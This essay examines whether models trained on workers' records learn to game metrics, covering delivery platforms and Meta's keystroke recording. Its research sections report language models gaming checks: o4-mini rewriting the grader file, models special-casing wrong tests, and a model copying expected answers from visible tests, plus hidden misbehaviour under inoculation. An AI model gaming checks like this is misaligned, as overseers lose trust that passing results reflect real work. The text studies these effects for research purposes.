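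This wider misbehavior is weak evidence that the models had learned to cheat, because Tan and colleagues also produced it by training models to express unpopular tastes that involve no cheating, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. For a company that clones its workers' behavior, it matters more whether a model that has learned one way to game a score will find others.

### Hacks that passed the filter

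*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that a model can either solve or game. The model must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by rewriting the check to accept anything. The researchers can always tell whether the model solved the task because they can check the arithmetic themselves.

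The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 187 of these, or 1.2 percent, were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The filter couldn't have removed any of the hacks, since an attempt only counts as a hack if it passes. Similarly, an engineer who kept only on-time deliveries would keep every late delivery that a courier had marked "delivered" in the lobby to beat the deadline.

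Khalifa and colleagues then trained other models to imitate these attempts, and those models hardly ever hacked. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a habit that appears in 1 percent of entries has little effect on a clone. But when the researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the check, most of the larger ones began hacking within 100 training steps.

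Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when it imitated o4-mini first, it ended up hacking on 96.3 percent of problems. When the researchers removed the hacks from o4-mini's demonstrations, the model's hacking stayed near zero, and it solved about 78 percent of problems legitimately.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an action that the model sometimes takes. A clone that hacks once in 100 attempts will do so about 40 times in 4,000 practice problems and get the full reward each time, so the training can make hacking more common. A delivery company would run the same risk if it cloned its couriers and then trained the clone to raise its on-time rate. Testing the clone before that training might not reveal the problem.

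Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked, even after imitating o4-mini. The smaller Llama3.2-3B hacked less than 20 percent of the time, but this rose to about 80 percent when hacks made up at least 5 percent of a set of 2,000 examples. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues started with learned to hack without any demonstrations, so a model that games a metric hasn't necessarily learned to do so from people.

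The hacking also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues used another model to judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were hacks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be hacks rose from 3 percent before any training to 38 percent after both stages. The model couldn't rewrite the check here, so it copied expected answers from the visible tests into its programs, a different trick from the one it had learned. Imitation alone may not be enough to make the hacking spread, since Qwen3-8B was at 3 percent after imitation and reached 17 percent only after reinforcement learning.

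### Honest answers that taught hacking

Removing the hacks worked for Khalifa and colleagues, but it may not always be enough. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on honest answers, and it hacked more often afterward.

The researchers used programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test required it to return 20 for 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating that input as a special case. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and said it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. It special-cased the input 28 percent of the time. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only ones without special-casing, leaving 146 examples.

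They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o-mini on the problems and its own honest answers. The model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. It hacked less often when they left the instruction in place during training.

The proposed explanation is that each example also included the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered adding a special case to get around a wrong test, then decided to write the correct program first. Training on the whole text makes both the honest answer and such thoughts more likely. On a new problem, the model thinks about passing the tests more often and sometimes acts on these thoughts.

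The same 146 examples also made GPT-4o hack more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less after training on them, but still more than when the instruction stayed in place. This suggests that the effect depends on what the text says and not on a quirk of GPT-4o-mini. A reader suggested a more direct test, training on the answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable. One of the researchers checked many of the examples by hand and found two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. They removed these. The same effect had appeared earlier in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

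A log with one row per decision contains no reasoning, so a model can't learn gaming from it in exactly this way. A log of every step a worker takes is more like the reasoning text. Suppose an Uber driver hides from a passenger to collect the no-show fee, but the passenger finds the car after three minutes and completes the trip. An engineer who kept only completed trips would keep this one, and a model trained on the driver's movements could learn to hide. The explanations that some data labelers write with their answers are even more like the reasoning in the experiment.

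The two studies also differ in what the demonstrators were trying to do. Khalifa and colleagues' o4-mini was not instructed to cheat, so its honest attempts were probably ordinary problem solving. Azarbal and colleagues' demonstrator was under pressure to pass the tests on every problem, including those it answered honestly. Couriers who pay a fine for lateness are also under pressure on every order. Filtering the couriers' log by real outcomes would still help, but it might leave more of the tendency to game than it did in *Countdown-Code*.

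### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. Asked for its favorite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before. Tan and colleagues repeated this with owls. GPT-4.1 named the owl about 10 percent of the time before training and 25 percent after training on about 30,000 examples.

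Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student largely had to share a base model, meaning that both started from the same trained network. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a plausible reason. A liking for cats slightly shifts the teacher's choice of numbers, and the shift depends on the teacher's internal structure. A student with the same structure can reproduce the shift by acquiring the same liking, while a student built differently will probably reproduce it in some other way. A courier and a clone don't share a base model, so the courier's resentment of the platform probably wouldn't pass to the clone through honest deliveries. If it did, no filter would catch it.

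Later work has weakened this condition but not removed it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models and measured how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every untreated student in the comparison group. This happened for 97 percent of students when the teacher and student were the same model, and the preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, it happened for 14 percent, and the typical rise was 2.5 points.

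Newer and larger models show the same gap between students from the teacher's model family and students from other families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists named it in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference, using a Qwen3.6 teacher that was very good at counting letters. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions made another copy of Qwen3.6 better at counting letters, but a Nemotron model trained on them scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

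The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The Qwen model named the wolf 50.4 percent of the time with the same opening instructions as in training, but only 12.9 percent without them. Nief and colleagues also report that the effect disappears when training updates all of a model's weights instead of just a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

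A courier is a person and has no base model to share with the clone. The weak transfers between different models all involve networks trained on large amounts of text, so they are little evidence about transfer from a person. A clone can copy the courier behavior recorded in the log, but there is no good reason to expect it to pick up couriers' hidden attitudes through this kind of transfer.

One exception is a labeler who has a language model do the work, because the company may use that model's output to train a model from the same family. The teacher and student could then share a base model, and removing suspicious entries might not be enough.

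### Asking for the gaming during training

An engineer who can't remove the gaming from the training data can label it instead. In inoculation prompting, the engineer adds an instruction to engage in the unwanted behavior to each training example, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The model learns to behave this way when instructed, so training does less to make it behave this way otherwise.

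Tan and colleagues trained a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and left it out when testing the model, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish predictable, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

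Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on reward hacking. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that returned the expected answer for one visible test. To inoculate it, they added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The inoculated models hacked less and wrote more correct programs than those trained without the instructions. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training even though every training example was a hack, probably because it had learned to write valid code and follow the format. Unrelated instructions, such as one against using C#, worked much worse.

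In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on 24,000 human-written replies from a Reddit debating forum, selected for being both persuasive and toxic. They tried five instructions, including each one during training and leaving it out afterward. Four, which asked for a mean or harassing reply, made the trained model less toxic. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would "trigger a moderation API", did not.

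Inoculation also helps explain why Azarbal and colleagues found nearly as much hacking after training on honest answers as after training only on hacks. The hacks-only training kept the instruction to pass the tests at any cost, which would have worked like an inoculation prompt. When they removed that instruction, training on hacks produced the most hacking.

### When inoculation fails

Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked as an inoculation, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In preliminary tests, inoculation seemed to wear off with longer training. It also made two of six models more likely to follow instructions asking for the bad behavior.

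The label also has to describe the right behavior. Tan and colleagues inoculated models against the *School of Reward Hacks* data with "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions and made the models much less likely to hack on new programming problems, but they still hacked on tasks like those in the training data. This last result is less certain because the grading instructions printed for that test are about security flaws, apparently by mistake. A delivery company would mostly care about the habit in its own log, so it would need a label that describes pressing "arrived" early.

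Inoculation may also hide a behavior instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. Tan and colleagues also found that telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" could set off the harmful behavior it had learned from insecure code.

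Diluting bad examples with good ones had a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no harmful answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 percent of the time when asked the same about a fishing trip. Similarly, a clone that pressed "delivered" early only at the tower with slow elevators could pass a citywide test.

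Even so, inoculation can reduce misbehavior when the trigger is present, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in training its production models. Khalifa and colleagues compared it with other remedies on their arithmetic task. Inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but the model solved fewer problems early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the hacks before the imitation stage worked better, but it requires knowing which examples are hacks.

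### A label for a work log

Where Eleme has a beacon in the restaurant, an engineer can replace a false arrival time with the correct one instead of labeling it. A label is more useful when the company knows that couriers game the metric but can't tell which entries are affected. The engineer could then add the same description to every row, for example that couriers sometimes press "arrived" early to avoid blame for a late order. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculating with clean data did not significantly harm the skills they were training, and that the method still worked when half the examples were honest. Labeling honest rows might therefore do little damage.

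The label could even cover changes in couriers' behavior, which no beacon can detect. An engineer could state that couriers sometimes avoid shortcuts to look normal on the customer's map. But the model would need to have learned what couriers do otherwise. A language model can write honest code when it stops hacking because it was trained on many honest programs. Its training data probably contains much less about the shortcuts through a particular Shanghai mall.

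A model that learns only from the log has even less knowledge to help it interpret the label. The label is a column that never varies, like the pay rule in an old log, so the model learns nothing from it. Tan and colleagues found a similar limit with the instruction "You are Alice", which inoculated the model against speaking German only if they had first taught it that Alice speaks German.

Another possible label is the rule each worker faced. The company already knows this for every row, and using it doesn't require accusing anyone of gaming. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested a similar idea. They trained a model to say whether a user's addition was correct, but also rewarded it whenever it accepted a wrong sum. The size of this reward varied, and a label in the prompt stated it. When given a label of zero (no reward for accepting a wrong sum),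 which it had never seen in training, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong sums, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without labels. Randomly assigned labels didn't help. The result was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs showed no real improvement.

That experiment used reinforcement learning, while another, by Harris and colleagues, used imitation. They trained a model on political articles labeled with their progressive or conservative slant, then asked it for "unbiased" writing. The model was even-handed in 64.8 percent of tests, compared with 49.8 percent without labels. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0 percent, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

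A platform could try this if its riders work under different penalties, as some riders in China did. Running the clone with the penalty set to zero is safer if some riders in the log had no penalty. Otherwise the clone has to extrapolate to penalty-free behavior, as the model did in the addition experiment. Dubiński and colleagues' results also suggest testing the clone on orders with tight deadlines, which might trigger the old behavior because they resemble the label.

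### Demonstrations by workers under a metric

None of these studies trained a model on data from workers who were gaming a metric. Models produced the demonstrations in the arithmetic and perfect-labels experiments, and researchers adapted existing programming problems for the inoculation tests on hacking. People wrote the Reddit replies, but they weren't paid per reply, and the researchers selected the toxic ones.

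A program that rewrites its own test is visibly cheating, and a language model has probably read about that kind of cheating. By contrast, an early "arrived" in a delivery log looks the same as a true one, so a model trained on the log has no sign that anything is wrong. It seems less likely to develop a general tendency to cheat and more likely to copy the early entries as normal timing. That would make the gaming narrower but harder to notice, because the model would have no reasoning about tests or fines for anyone to read.

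An experiment with content moderators could directly test whether a model learns gaming from the workers it imitates. Researchers could choose posts with carefully established correct answers, pay one group of moderators a flat wage and another for agreeing with an auditor, and train a copy of the same model on each group's decisions. If the second copy made more of the auditor's mistakes on new posts, it would have learned them from people working under a metric. Giving both groups the same training and time per post would help rule out other explanations.

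## Deployed systems trained on workers' records

Platforms have trained models on workers' records for years, mostly to forecast what workers will do. A forecast that a courier will press "arrived" early can be correct, and the platform can use it to adjust for the early press. A model that reported arrivals in the courier's place would make the same false reports. Because most of these systems only make forecasts, they are better evidence that gamed records end up in training data than that models learn to game metrics.

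### False arrivals at Eleme

Eleme penalized couriers for lateness, and more than half of the arrival reports checked in Shanghai were made before the courier arrived. Ding and colleagues write that Eleme used these inaccurate times to assign orders and showed them to customers, which made both the assignments and the customers' experience worse. The assignment software relied on the reports to locate couriers, but it didn't imitate the couriers' behavior.

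Suppose a courier accepts an order at 12:00, presses "arrived" at 12:05, actually arrives at 12:12 and leaves with the food at 12:13. The log shows a 5-minute trip and an 8-minute wait, but the trip took 12 minutes and the wait took one. A model trained on many such orders would predict faster trips and slower kitchens than the real ones. The assignment software might also give this courier a second order from the same restaurant at 12:06, although another courier was closer.

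An early "arrived" doesn't affect a forecast of the whole delivery, because the total is 13 minutes either way. But pressing "delivered" in the lobby can take ten minutes off the recorded total, and a platform that used those records to set deadlines could end up giving riders less time.

### Predicting a courier's route

*MRGRP* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which stop a Meituan courier carrying several orders will make next, so that the platform can estimate arrival times and assign new orders. Its inputs include the distance to each stop, the promised delivery times and which pickup belongs to which delivery. It predicts one stop at a time and updates the distances and the time remaining after each prediction.

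Meituan's earlier software used a few hand-chosen features and ignored couriers' preferences. This was a serious weakness because couriers' real routes often differ a lot from the recommended ones. On Meituan's platform, the new model predicted routes with an accuracy of 0.819, and its error in placing stops within the route was about 32 percent lower than the old software's.

A model like this becomes more accurate by learning couriers' habits, including any that come from gaming. Liu and colleagues give the example of a courier choosing between a nearby delivery that isn't urgent and a distant one that is. The rider who passed one customer's house to reach a more urgent order faced the same choice, and the nearer customer canceled. If most riders would also pass the nearer house, an accurate model should predict it. The platform could then give the nearer order to someone else or show that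 customer a realistic arrival time.

Meituan uses the model to predict couriers' routes, so its accuracy measures how well it anticipates couriers, not whether their routes are good. If the platform turned these predictions into directions, it would be telling new couriers to follow the habits of the couriers in the training data, even if the new couriers had no reason of their own to do so.

ILRoute, another model for Meituan's couriers, is closer to behavioral cloning in its method, though it is still a forecasting model. *Learning to Estimate Package Delivery Time* (Yi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as using imitation learning to predict routes in online food ordering.

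Yi and colleagues built their own model for JD Logistics, and one of their examples shows how hard a habit can be to interpret. Two parcels have similar deadlines and are about equally far from the courier, but most couriers deliver the same one first. The route to the other passes a traffic safety inspection, which takes extra time. Avoiding the delay may be sensible, but some couriers might also be avoiding a fine for an unsafe vehicle. The model can predict which parcel a courier will deliver first without any information about the courier's reason.

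JD used this model to track more than 2,000 couriers in Beijing and help station managers allocate work. Stations that used it had an on-time rate 0.68 percent higher than those that didn't, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some JD couriers also confirm deliveries early to meet deadlines. If JD calculates the on-time rate from those confirmations, part of the difference could come from couriers confirming sooner when a manager asks about a predicted delay.

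### Amazon's graded routes

Amazon has also tried to learn from drivers who don't follow the planned route. In 2021 it ran a public challenge with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and gave competitors 6,112 past delivery routes from American cities. The data included each route's stops, the order in which the driver visited them and the travel times between them. Amazon graded each route's quality as high, medium or low.

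Competitors then ordered the stops on new routes, and the organizers scored each ordering on how closely it matched the driver's own. The winning team, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, combined a search for short routes with patterns found in the drivers' data, such as finishing one zone before starting the next.

The grades gave competitors a way to favor good demonstrations over bad ones. But if a grade depends on speed or on-time delivery, choosing the best-graded routes could also favor drivers who mark parcels as delivered too early. The test couldn't expose this problem because it compared each answer with a driver's route, so a competitor who found a faster and safer order than the driver's would have scored worse.

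The challenge therefore tested how well models could imitate drivers, and its scores can't show whether the resulting routes would have served customers better.

### Riders' speed and shrinking deadlines

Delivery deadlines in China got much shorter between 2016 and 2019. In Chuang's translation of the *Renwu* investigation, a former Meituan station manager recalls that riders had up to an hour to deliver three kilometers away in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. *Renwu* says that riders' own data helped push them to go faster. If so, riders who broke traffic rules to be on time may have trained the software to give everyone less time.

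This could happen in principle. Suppose a legal trip takes 35 minutes, and riding against traffic saves five, as one Shanghai rider estimated. If 60 percent of riders do it, the average trip takes 32 minutes. A platform that set the deadline at the average would make every law-abiding rider three minutes late. If they started riding against traffic too, the average would fall to 30 minutes and the platform would cut the deadline again.

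The deadline would then stay at 30 minutes unless riders found other ways to save time. Riding against the traffic therefore can't explain the whole drop from 60 minutes to 38. Another Shanghai rider thought that obeying every rule would halve the orders he could deliver, so the effect could be larger, but both figures are riders' guesses.

Managers may have decided to shorten the deadlines themselves. Between 2016 and 2019, Meituan sent the station manager three notices to speed up, which suggests deliberate decisions more than a model learning gradually, although Meituan may have looked at riders' times before making those decisions. Better software could also have shortened deliveries without anyone riding faster. In 2017 Meituan's engineers wrote that improved order assignment let four riders do work that had needed five.

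The day after *Renwu* published its investigation, Meituan announced that it would allow riders eight minutes of flexible time. The company could evidently change the time limit without waiting for riders' behavior to change.

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had contacted nearly a hundred riders over four years. She described their rule-breaking as an "inverse algorithm" that the software's control forced them to adopt. She also believed that shrinking delivery times were the most important cause of the rise in accidents. Her research supports the claim that short deadlines lead riders to break rules, but not that this rule-breaking then makes the deadlines shorter.

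Meituan disclosed more about how it sets delivery deadlines in September 2021, after government agencies urged platforms to relax them. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company makes four estimates and uses the longest. A machine learning model makes one from the order's details and local supply and demand. The other three allow for conditions in the city, the time each step usually takes, and the distance.

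If Meituan gets the usual time for each step from its log, riders would shorten that estimate by riding faster or by pressing "delivered" in the lobby. The effect is limited because Meituan sets the deadline by its longest estimate. Suppose the estimate based on each step is 38 minutes and the next longest is 36. If riders' times brought the first down to 30, the deadline would still be 36 minutes unless the other estimate also fell, which it might if Meituan trained its machine learning model on the same deliveries.

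The disclosure makes the feedback plausible but doesn't confirm it. It also came two years after the period *Renwu* described, and Meituan may have set deadlines differently during that period. Competition between platforms could also have shortened deadlines, whatever the riders did.

A traffic crackdown would be a better test, because it slows riders for a reason unrelated to the software. If deadlines later got longer in the district with the crackdown but not in similar districts nearby, riders' slower times would be a likely cause.

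Shanghai's Pudong district tried something close to this by making riders wear electronic vests and giving them penalty points for traffic offenses. But *Renwu* found that the policy had little effect on rule-breaking, partly because riders learned to game the points. The penalty was 12 points for not wearing a vest, 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against traffic. Some riders wore the vest and kept breaking the rules. Far fewer wore it after dark, when the police had gone off duty.

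### Directions against the traffic

There is less reason to think that riders taught Meituan's navigation to send them against traffic. Caodao, a video blogger who worked for Meituan for less than a week, found that the app was giving her walking directions, according to Chuang's translation. People can walk either way along a road, so the shortest walking route will sometimes take a scooter against traffic. The app also based its time estimates on the shortest route, even when most of it went the wrong way.

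Riders reported other errors that imitation doesn't explain well. One said the app had directed him over an overpass closed to scooters and straight through a wall. No rider could have gone through the wall, although a GPS error might make it look as if one had. Another rider complained that the app measured distance in a straight line, giving five kilometers for a seven-kilometer trip.

Riders' records could still have made the problem worse if Meituan used them to choose between routes. A researcher could check this by looking at the app's directions on newly opened roads that no rider had used yet. If the app sent riders the wrong way there too, those directions couldn't have come from records of riders on those roads.

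Some platforms have since changed their directions and penalties. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, reports that Eleme, now called Taobao Instant Commerce, signed an agreement with representatives of Shanghai's couriers in April 2025 covering pay, order assignment, delivery times and routes. Che Zhenyu, a courier and team leader, said the app sometimes used to direct couriers against traffic, but had not done so to him since the update. This doesn't show whether the old directions came from a walking map or from riders' records, because the company could have blocked wrong-way routes in either case.

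The platform has also replaced fines for lateness with a score in dozens of cities. Couriers gain points for on-time deliveries and lose them for late ones, so they still have a metric to game. Meituan was testing a similar policy in more than 70 cities, and JD had announced a trial in 25.

Trials like these could provide the before-and-after comparison that the Shanghai beacon studies lacked, with couriers in other cities as a control group. Li also describes a helmet that lets couriers report an arrival by voice. It should reduce mistakes by couriers whose hands are full, but it wouldn't stop anyone from reporting early on purpose.

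Shanghai police said traffic violations and accidents involving riders had declined since the changes. But a model trained on the platform's older records could still learn the faster riding from when couriers faced fines.

### A support assistant trained on top performers

The best evidence that training on high-scoring workers can turn out well comes from a customer-support assistant studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). Unlike the route models, the assistant suggested what a worker should do next.

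The assistant helped agents at a business software company answer customers' questions in text chats. Its developer built it with a version of GPT-3 and past chats, along with data on whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took and whether the agent was a top performer. The training favored replies like those of top performers. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

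Agents got access to the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Across 5,172 agents, issues resolved per hour rose by about 15 percent. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most.

That result alone doesn't rule out gaming. An agent can raise the number by ending difficult chats quickly and marking them resolved, and an assistant trained on such chats could learn polite ways to get rid of customers. But the researchers also looked at outcomes that would probably get worse if this happened. The share of chats resolved rose slightly, customer satisfaction didn't clearly change on average, and customers were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager.

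The most skilled and experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. They may have given up some quality for speed. A simpler explanation is that they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves.

The assistant also had fewer opportunities to game metrics than a courier's clone would. It could suggest replies but couldn't mark a chat as resolved, so it couldn't copy agents who did so falsely. Agents could reject suggestions that brushed the customer off. The assistant's developer had also trained it to prefer replies that showed empathy and pointed to the right documents, so it wasn't trained only for speed.

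Perhaps the top performers didn't game much. If they scored well because they knew the product and explained it clearly, other agents had a lot to learn from them. The study doesn't measure how many of the training chats contained gaming, so it can't show whether the assistant avoided copying any. But it shows that choosing demonstrators by their scores doesn't always make the service worse.

A company with a similar assistant could check how many customers came back with the same problem within a week. An assistant that taught agents to close chats early would raise that number, even if the agents marked every chat as resolved.

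### Meta's recordings of computer work

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its American employees used their work computers, in a program it called the Model Capability Initiative. The software captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*). It ran on a list of work-related apps and websites, and Meta hoped to build agents that could do office tasks by themselves (Allwork.Space, 2026, *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models*).

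Meta told employees that its models were good at coding but still struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. To build agents for everyday computer tasks, it said, "our models need real examples of how people actually use them", as quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026). The recordings of employees' computer use would suit behavioral cloning well, because each screenshot shows a situation and the next click or keystroke is the employee's action.

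A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the company wouldn't use the recordings to assess performance. If employees believed this, they had little reason to try to look busy while being recorded. But they may still have had targets in their ordinary work, and the recordings would capture whatever they did to meet them. For example, an employee judged on how many support tickets they closed might close one without fixing the problem, and an agent trained on the recording could learn to do the same.

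At first, Meta employees couldn't opt out of the recording. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, describes a future where "our agents primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Two days after the recording began, Meta announced that it would cut about 10 percent of its workforce. Some employees feared that their recordings would help build their replacements, and others worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details.

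By early June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the program. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for a full exemption, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. The petitioners said this wasn't enough and demanded that Meta scrap the program.

The pauses would also have changed the training data. If employees stopped the recording whenever they handled sensitive documents, a model trained on the rest would have few examples of how to handle them carefully. Exemptions could similarly reduce the examples from some jobs if employees in those jobs were more likely to ask for them.

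Meta suspended the program on June 22, after finding that employees across the company could see some of the data. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that the exposed material included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

The program was still suspended in September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then more than 1,800 people had signed the petition, and Meta said that taking part would be optional if the program returned. As of October 28, Token Runner had found no change in the program's status.

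Making the program optional would protect employees who object, but the volunteers might work differently from everyone else. An engineer would need to know which jobs the volunteers did and whether they were more comfortable with recording because their work was more routine.

Stan describes the recordings as going into Meta's models, but Business Standard reports that Meta hasn't explained how it used them or said whether it trained models on them. Unless a model trained on them is identified, nobody outside the company can check whether an agent copied employees' habits.

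### Faked computer activity

In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo had fired more than a dozen employees after reviewing claims that they had simulated keyboard activity to look as if they were working. People can buy a "mouse jiggler", a device or program that moves the cursor so that a computer doesn't appear idle. Employees who are scored on how much they use AI tools have a similar incentive, because they can raise their scores by sending prompts they don't need.

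When workers simulate activity by moving the cursor at random, their logs record work that didn't happen. If an engineer trained an office agent on these logs and removed idle periods to save computing time, honest breaks would disappear but the simulated activity would remain. The agent might then learn to move the cursor for no reason. Random movements would be fairly easy to filter out because they don't open a file, complete a form or change anything else on the screen.

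It would be harder to detect an employee who opened real documents and scrolled through them only to look busy. The screenshots would resemble ordinary work, so the engineer would have to check whether the employee later used anything in those documents.

None of this is evidence about Meta's recordings. The published accounts describe employees objecting to the program, not faking their activity. Meta's promise not to use the recordings in performance assessments also gave them less reason to fake it.
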